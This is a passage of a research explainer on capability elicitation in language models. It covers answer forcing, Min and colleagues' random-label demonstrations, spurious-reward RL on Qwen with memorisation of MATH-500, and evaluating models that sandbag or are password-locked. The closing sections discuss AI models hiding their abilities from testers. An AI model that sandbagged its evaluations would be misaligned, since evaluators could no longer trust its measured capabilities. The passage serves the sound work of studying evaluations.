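Answer forcing can look like elicitation. If C is correct on 40% of the questions and the other letters on 20% each, a suffix can learn to favour C from very little information. Accuracy rises from 25% to 40%, while the lowest possible loss without using the questions falls only from 2 bits to 1.92. Later examples add almost nothing, so the measure proposed by Donoway and colleagues has a small total and a falling value per example, as in elicitation. They warn that it doesn't reveal whether better predictions come from understanding or from statistical regularities, so the tester has to rule out forcing before she uses it.

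Teaching can look like elicitation too, when all the suffix supplies is a short rule such as choosing the longest option.

A few hundred bits can elicit a large gain in performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If each parameter takes 16 bits, a 20-token suffix has the capacity of about 19 parameters. The comparison is rough, because searching over tokens may use bits less efficiently than training parameters does, and some of the gap may have come from learning the answer format.

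### Examples with the wrong labels

Another way to test whether a gain comes from teaching is to corrupt the answers and see whether the gain remains. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this by replacing the correct labels with random ones in the prompt's worked examples. They tested 12 models on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. For nearly all the models, performance fell by no more than five points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

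Random labels are sometimes right (half the time on a two-label task), so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. With these, one model kept 92% of its gain on classification and all of its gain on multiple choice, compared with having no examples. Another kept 97% on multiple choice but lost nearly ten points on classification.

Other features of the examples mattered more. When the models had to predict a label from a text, they scored 5 to 16 points lower if the examples used random English words as labels than if they used random labels from the correct set. In most set-ups, the models also did much worse when the examples were made from unrelated text. The examples evidently helped the models recognize what kind of text and which answers to expect, and much of the skill of matching texts to answers came from pretraining.

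Later work qualified this result. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the effect of correct labels varied with the experimental set-up, including model size and prompt wording. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) showed that models do use the labels and can learn new tasks from them, though preferences from pretraining persist. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models tested could learn tasks with systematically swapped labels.

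If a gain remains when the labels are random, it can't depend on the correct pairing of questions and answers, so the labels are less likely to have taught the model something. But if the gain disappears, that doesn't show that the correct labels taught it anything, because consistently wrong labels can also lead the model to follow a different rule.

### Random rewards and remembered answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the training makes rewarded answers more likely. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 29.1 points from 49.4%. Random rewards still raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

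Random rewards contain no information about the correct answers, so they can't have taught the model any mathematics. Shao and colleagues attributed much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training with random rewards, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Afterwards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its solutions.

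A fixed string could produce much of the same gain. Starting every reply with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen's score to 64.4% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 36.8% to 15.2%. A paragraph of Latin placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen's score more, to 68.8%. The share of replies the grader could read rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%, which suggests that better formatting accounted for a small part of the improvement. Shao and colleagues note that other random prompts didn't always help.

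Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that Qwen had seen MATH-500 before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

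Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. They conclude that spurious rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. Shao and colleagues had also found that most of the gains disappeared on problems from a competition held after the models' release.

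Memorisation may not explain the whole gain, although the evidence for it is strong. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which remembered answers alone can't explain. Long arithmetic expressions are also a different task from MATH-500, so a method might help with one and not the other.

The size of a gain also depends on the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowered Qwen's score before training, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that some reported gains from reinforcement learning, including those from spurious rewards, were measured against baselines that were too low.

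Researchers still disagree about how random rewards work. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far each training step can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit only restricts decreases. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasises changes in how spread out the model's probabilities are, while *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to layers that switch the model from reasoning to memorised answers.

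Retrieving a memorised answer counts as elicitation, because the information was already in the weights, but it doesn't show that the model can solve new problems. The credited-gain calculation doesn't separate recall from that ability. A tester who used Llama as the ability-absent model would have credited all of Qwen's gain to mathematical ability, since random rewards gave Llama no improvement. Holding questions out of the suffix search doesn't help if the model saw them in pretraining. The tester needs newly written questions, or at least a check on whether the model can complete the old ones from their opening words.

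### What each result justifies

If a credited gain is clearly above zero on new questions and appears again in repeated searches, it is evidence that the model has the ability. It doesn't set an upper limit on that ability. In the invented example, the suffix failed to recover about a third of the hidden performance, and even the password might not bring out everything the model can do.

Without the controls, a rise from 24% to 61% might or might not come from elicitation. A tester who is worried about a dangerous ability should investigate the rise before anyone relies on the lower score. If the model known to lack the ability then gains just as much, the rise is not evidence of a hidden ability, but the suspect model might still have it.

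A failed search for a hidden ability is weaker evidence than a successful one, especially if the search often misses abilities that are there. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding an ability. Her search finds hidden abilities in 60% of the models that have them and gives a false alarm in 5% of those that don't. A success raises her estimate to 92%, while a failure lowers it only to 30%. If the search found just 20% of hidden abilities, a failure would lower her estimate only to 46%.

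An evaluator can estimate how often elicitation succeeds on password-locked models, but the rate may be lower for a model that sandbags for other reasons. The rate can also depend on small choices in the method, such as how far Le and colleagues had to shift a model's internal states.
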